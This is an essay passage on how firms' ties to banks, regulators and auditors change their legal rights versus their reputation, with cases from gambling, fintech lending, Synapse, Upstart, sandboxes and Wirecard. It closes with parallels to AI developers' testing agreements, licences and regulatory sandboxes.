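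In Australia, Harry Kakavas sued the Crown casino in Melbourne after losing about A$20 million. He had bet A$1.479 billion at baccarat in little more than a year, according to the High Court of Australia's *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013). He claimed that Crown had engaged in unconscionable conduct by exploiting his addiction. Crown had previously barred him from the casino and readmitted him after he supplied a psychologist's report. According to Stacks Law Firm, Crown's defence quoted the report's description of him as someone who had "conquered his past demons". The court unanimously ruled for Crown, holding that he could make rational decisions in his own interests, including deciding to stop gambling for a time.

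William Hill's self-exclusion scheme created the only duty the company broke, though it paid no damages for the breach. Crown's exclusion procedure, by contrast, helped the company by producing a document that made Kakavas look recovered. Neither court inferred from the existence of a programme that the company had treated its customer well, although Edelman's theory would predict that inference. CMS's *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair* describes a later case, brought by a man who lost almost £1.5 million, in which the English courts confirmed that operators owe customers no general duty of care. Regulators can still punish a company for breaking its licence terms, but in an English civil court a bookmaker takes on less risk by advertising its concern for customers in general than by promising a particular customer to refuse his bets.

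## Financial technology firms, their partner banks and regulators

Financial technology companies, or fintechs, offer loans, accounts and payments online. Some of their partners give them legal rights, such as the right to charge more interest than a state allows. Others only make them look safer, and customers often can't tell which kind of partner a fintech has. A similar difference separates William Hill's promise to refuse one gambler's bets, which bound it in court, from its general policy on social responsibility, which did not.

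### Lending through a bank

Many American states cap the interest on consumer loans and require lenders to hold a state licence. But federal law allows an insured state-chartered bank to charge borrowers in other states any rate its home state permits. An online lender can share this advantage by paying a bank to issue its loans. The customer applies on the lender's website, the bank makes the loan, and a few days later the lender or its investors buy it and start collecting the interest. The lender also gets a bank's name on the contract, but the legal advantage alone would be reason enough for the arrangement.

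Critics call this "rent-a-bank". States that object argue that the financial technology firm is the "true lender", so the state's interest rate cap applies. To decide, a court has to look beyond the contract and determine who supplied the money, who bore the risk and who chose which applicants got loans.

CashCall, a Californian lender, tried the arrangement twice. According to the Ninth Circuit's *CFPB v. CashCall* (2022), it first paid two banks to issue loans outside California. Maryland fined it $5.6 million, West Virginia also penalised it, and the banks withdrew under pressure from a federal regulator. In 2009 CashCall made a nearly identical arrangement with Western Sky, a company that a member of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe had set up on the tribe's reservation. Western Sky's contracts stated that tribal law governed the loans, although a scholar of federal Indian law had advised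 CashCall that the plan "should work but likely won't". The loans carried interest of 89% to 169%.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued CashCall in 2013 and won. CashCall had supplied the money, bought every loan before the borrower had paid anything, and promised to cover Western Sky's legal costs. The appeals court called Western Sky's role "economically nonexistent" and applied the law of the borrowers' own states, under which the loans were invalid. But it declined to set a general test for identifying a true lender, and it noted that banks raise different questions because federal law overrides some state limits for them. CashCall's defeat therefore does not show that a lender working with a real bank would lose.

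Hiring respected lawyers helped CashCall for a while. The trial judge found that the company wasn't reckless, partly because it had hired "highly regarded regulatory counsel". The Ninth Circuit thought this finding debatable but let it stand for the scheme's early years. It held that the company had been reckless from September 2013, by which time several states had taken action. The trial judge then raised the penalty from $10.3 million to about $33.3 million and added $134.1 million in restitution, according to the CFPB's *CashCall, Inc.; WS Funding, LLC; Delbert Services Corporation; and J. Paul Reddam*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

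In 2017 Colorado sued two online lenders, Avant and Marlette, that worked with real banks, WebBank in Utah and Cross River Bank in New Jersey. Colorado argued that the online companies were the true lenders because they held the economic interest in the loans and bore the risk, according to RMAI, a trade association for debt buyers. In June 2020 the court ruled for Colorado on a different ground, that even if the banks had made the loans, the online companies that took them over could not take on the banks' legal position, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Attorney General Announces Landmark Settlement in True Lender Litigation Actions* (2020).

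The parties settled that August. The banks and their partners agreed to charge Coloradans no more than 36%, and the online companies agreed to hold a state licence, according to the Colorado Attorney General (2020). They paid the state $1,050,000, plus $500,000 for a school programme on managing money. The banks also had to control the terms of credit and keep the right to refuse a loan, and state regulators could examine the online companies, Banking Dive reported. In return, Colorado promised the companies it would not sue over loans that met these terms. This safe harbour was to last five years, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado settlement provides a possible path forward* (2020).

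Colorado thus let the partnerships continue, provided the banks did what a borrower would assume a bank does. The settlement left open who the true lender was, and federal policy on that question has changed with politics. In October 2020 the regulator of national banks issued a rule that generally treated the bank named in the contract as the lender, and Congress repealed it the following June.

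### The failure of Synapse

Synapse, a company most of its users had never heard of, connected apps such as Yotta and Juno, which offered savings accounts, with the banks that held the money. The banks kept customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse's ledger was supposed to record how much belonged to each person. This arrangement let an app offer something very like a bank account without a banking licence.

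Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024, and more than 100,000 people lost access to their savings. The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), as trustee. In June she reported that the banks held $180 million for customers whose balances totaled $265 million, a shortfall of $85 million, according to NBC Los Angeles. She later estimated the shortfall at between $65 million and $96 million and told regulators that many customers could not pay for food, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*.

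By November the banks had returned over $187 million, or 85% of the $219 million that they reportedly held for customers in May, according to the Synapse Trustee (2024). That percentage probably overstates the recovery, because the $219 million excludes money that nobody could find. Some customers got back far less, and sent Banking Dive screenshots showing payouts of $0.84 on a balance of $10,328 and $9.01 on $28,660. PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion* reported that the trustee eventually stopped trying to reconcile the records because the bankrupt company could not pay for the work.

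Many customers had not known that their money lacked direct insurance, although it sat in FDIC-insured banks, according to PYMNTS's *Trustee Report Sheds New Light on Synapse Bankruptcy*. Federal deposit insurance pays out when a bank fails, and none of these banks had failed. Customers had relied on the banks' standing to protect them from a risk that came from Synapse, the intermediary.

The main bank in the dispute was Evolve Bank & Trust, of Arkansas. Evolve Bank & Trust (2024) said that its priority was to work with the trustee to get customers their money as soon as the law allowed, while Synapse and the banks blamed one another for the shortfall. On 14 June 2024 the Federal Reserve Board (2024) ordered Evolve to correct its risk management and its controls against money laundering. Evolve needed prior approval to take on new fintech partners or offer new products to existing ones,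 according to the legal news site JD Supra. PYMNTS's *Evolve Was Served a Cease-and-Desist Order* noted that the order was separate from the bankruptcy. The order therefore does not establish that Evolve lost the customers' money.

Federal Reserve examiners found weaknesses in Evolve's risk management in August 2023, eight months before Synapse collapsed, and a review in January 2024 found more. Bank examinations are confidential, so customers went on trusting a bank whose supervisor was already dissatisfied with it. The findings suggest that Evolve was not well equipped to vet its partners, as supporters of the earned-trust view expect a respected institution to do.

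### Trials under a regulator's supervision

Regulators can be partners too. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product on a limited number of customers under the regulator's supervision. The company may get a temporary licence or advice on how the rules apply to it, and the regulator learns about the product before it spreads. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, and more than fifty countries have followed.

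The British sandbox was partly meant to help start-ups raise money, according to *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), an early version of the main study of the scheme. Investors struggle to judge a young company whose product may turn out to be illegal, and a place in the sandbox gives them some reassurance.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering the British regulator's sandbox. They were also 50% more likely to raise any capital. More of them survived, and they took out more patents. Because the regulator admitted companies in batches, the researchers could use the different entry dates to separate the sandbox's effect from market-wide changes such as a boom in fintech investment.

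The regulator still chose whom to admit, and a start-up may apply when it is already preparing to raise money. Comparing companies that entered at different dates helps with the first problem, since the regulator selected the later entrants too, but it helps less with the second. The patents suggest that the companies did more than gain a credential, though a company with more money can also afford more patents.

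*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that the sandbox had positive externalities, meaning benefits beyond the participating companies, possibly because a trial clarifies the rules for everyone. If a place in the sandbox only made participants look better than their rivals, those rivals should have suffered. The British results therefore support the claim that official partnerships attract money, but not that they do so only by improving a company's image. A sandbox changes both a company's legal position and its reputation, and the two effects can't be separated in the funding figures.

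### Upstart's no-action letters

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave some companies a no-action letter, a statement that it did not intend to act against a particular product. The first went to Upstart in September 2017. Upstart used machine learning to decide whom to lend to and at what price, and considered applicants' education and jobs as well as their credit scores. Such a model might break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, even if race was not one of its inputs.

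CFPB staff wrote in a letter that they did not currently intend to recommend action against Upstart under that law. In return, the company had to report regularly on its lending. The CFPB said the letter did not endorse any variable or modelling technique. According to Banking Dive, Upstart reported in 2019 that its model approved 27% more loans and that annual rates were 16% lower on average.

The CFPB issued Upstart a second letter in November 2020, for three years. Two weeks later Upstart sold shares to the public, with an initial market value of $1.88 billion, and in 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans through it, worth $11.8 billion. In its *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), the CFPB observed that competitors had similar models but that Upstart became a leader after getting the letter. Outsiders appeared to have read the letter as an endorsement.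 The order of events doesn't prove that the letter caused the growth, since Upstart may simply have had a better product. The agency's leadership had also changed by 2025, and the new officials disliked the programme they were describing.

In April 2022 Upstart told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that it wanted to add many new variables to its model. The agency asked for more time to review them, and Upstart gave up its no-action letter rather than wait. The letter had given the company official protection for almost five years, but the agency had never decided whether the model broke the law. In its June 2022 order ending the letter, the agency wrote that it "has not performed the analysis necessary" to decide this, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

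Upstart had also agreed to an independent monitor, after non-profit groups objected to its use of applicants' education. The monitor, a civil rights law firm, found that the model turned down Black applicants more often, by a margin that was "statistically and practically significant". Such a disparity does not settle whether a lender broke the law, and the monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to decide whether Upstart had. The monitor left in 2024 without reaching a conclusion, but its reports gave the public more information about discrimination in Upstart's model than the CFPB's disclaimer had.

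Payactiv, a payroll company that lets workers draw wages before payday, misused its approval more openly. In December 2020 the CFPB temporarily exempted it from liability under the law on disclosing loan costs. In June 2022 the agency told Payactiv that it might withdraw the exemption because the company had wrongly suggested in public that the CFPB endorsed its products. According to American Banker's *CFPB terminates Payactiv's sandbox approval order*, Payactiv said that it had changed its wording after talking to the agency. The company then asked to end the exemption so that it could change its fees.

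In January 2025 the CFPB reopened both programmes under new rules that addressed these problems. Companies could not advertise their approval, a practice the agency called "inherently deceptive to consumers". The agency would not approve only one company on a topic and would invite competitors to apply. Applications would be open to public comment, and an approval would lapse if the product changed materially. The agency would generally refuse applicants whose outside lawyers had worked for the CFPB. The new rules had little time to work because the CFPB withdrew both policies that May, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

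### BaFin and Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, had no partnership with BaFin, the German financial regulator, but BaFin helped it more than most companies' partners help them. In 2018 Wirecard had replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts every year for a decade. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* began publishing evidence of false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the share price fell sharply.

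BaFin responded by acting against short sellers, who borrow a company's shares, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply. On 17 February BaFin notified the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) that it would ban investors from opening or increasing net short positions in Wirecard. ESMA supported the ban, which lasted two months. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint for suspected market manipulation against people including two *Financial Times* journalists.

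BaFin had a legitimate reason to be suspicious, since short sellers had made money from attacks on Wirecard before. A regulator that suspects manipulation should investigate it. BaFin had not certified Wirecard's accounts, but investors could easily conclude from the short-selling ban that it thought the accusations were false. The ban also prevented new bets by the traders who had the strongest financial reason to look for fraud.

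In June 2020 EY refused to approve Wirecard's latest accounts because €1.9 billion was missing, and the company became insolvent. The police arrested its chief executive, Markus Braun. Its chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, disappeared, and Interpol was soon looking for him, according to AML Intelligence (2020). Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September.

It is still unclear why BaFin took Wirecard's side. In November 2020, ESMA reviewed BaFin's supervision of the company's financial reporting and found that BaFin lacked information about its employees' shareholdings. ESMA also saw a heightened risk that the finance ministry could influence BaFin, because BaFin had reported to the ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. The International Monetary Fund had warned in 2016 that the government and the industry could influence BaFin indirectly, through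 its budget and organisation (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2020). The German Green politician Sven Giegold complained that ESMA's review left out both the short-selling ban and the charges against the journalists. ESMA had chosen to focus on financial reporting, but it was also not the ideal body to judge the ban, because it had supported it.

Employees' shareholdings would fit the capture view, and a ministry's pride in a German technology company would fit the limited-effect view, but neither explanation depends on a partnership. The halo effect, which apparently led to smaller bribery fines for well-regarded companies, may also have contributed, because officials were comparing a DAX company that had a famous auditor with reporters who relied on leaked documents. If so, EY's approval of the accounts helped Wirecard more than any agreement with the regulator could have.

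### Legal rights and reputation

| Tie | What changed in law | What outsiders could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| A bank issues an online lender's loans | The loans can carry the rates that the bank's home state allows | The bank chose the borrower and set the terms |
| Apps hold savings at banks through Synapse | The apps can offer accounts without a banking licence | Insurance covers every loss |
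| British sandbox | The company may test its product under supervision | The regulator recommends the product |
| Upstart's no-action letters | One agency would not act against the model | The model does not discriminate |
| BaFin's ban on short selling | Traders could not open new bets against Wirecard | The accounts were sound |

One way to separate a tie's legal effect from its effect on reputation is to ask what a company would lose if the tie ended and nobody heard about it. Without its bank, Avant would immediately have been unable to lend in the same way. BaFin's ban would have helped Wirecard much less if investors hadn't known what the regulator thought.

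By this standard, most AI partnerships are about reputation, apart from the money and services exchanged. If a government institute stopped testing a developer's models, the developer would lose some useful advice but could still sell the same products. A testing agreement is therefore like Upstart's letter without the legal protection, and outsiders can misread it in the same way.

Procurement only sometimes gives a developer new rights against third parties. Ordinary software contracts don't, and neither did the $1 offers to federal agencies. A security clearance does, because a company can't handle classified work without one. Anthropic's facility clearance was therefore more like a bank charter than a form of publicity.

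A news licence changes a developer's legal position only for the articles it covers. OpenAI's agreement with the Guardian gives it no permission to copy *The New York Times*. A reader who sees a famous newspaper's name under a chatbot's answer might assume that the developer has paid for everything it uses, much as savers assumed that a bank's insurance covered the app. The risk grows with the number of companies involved. A university might buy a start-up's tutoring app that runs on another developer's model. Students would trust the app because of the university's name, even though the university had examined neither the model nor how the start-up handled their data.

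The European Union's code of practice is the closest thing in AI to a no-action letter, because signing it affects how the Commission supervises a developer. The AI Act also provides for AI sandboxes, where companies that follow the supervising authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act. Upstart's experience suggests that such protection is hard to maintain when models change quickly. It gave up its immunity because it wanted to change its model faster than the agency could review the changes, and AI developers release new models every few months. A regulator would have to either approve a version that soon goes out of use or let its approval cover later versions that it has not examined.

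Testing institutes could copy the CFPB's ban on advertising an approval, or at least require developers to mention what a test did not cover. Such a rule would be harder for them to enforce, because the CFPB could threaten Payactiv with the loss of a legal exemption, whereas an institute that relies on voluntary access could only correct the developer in public or stop testing its models.
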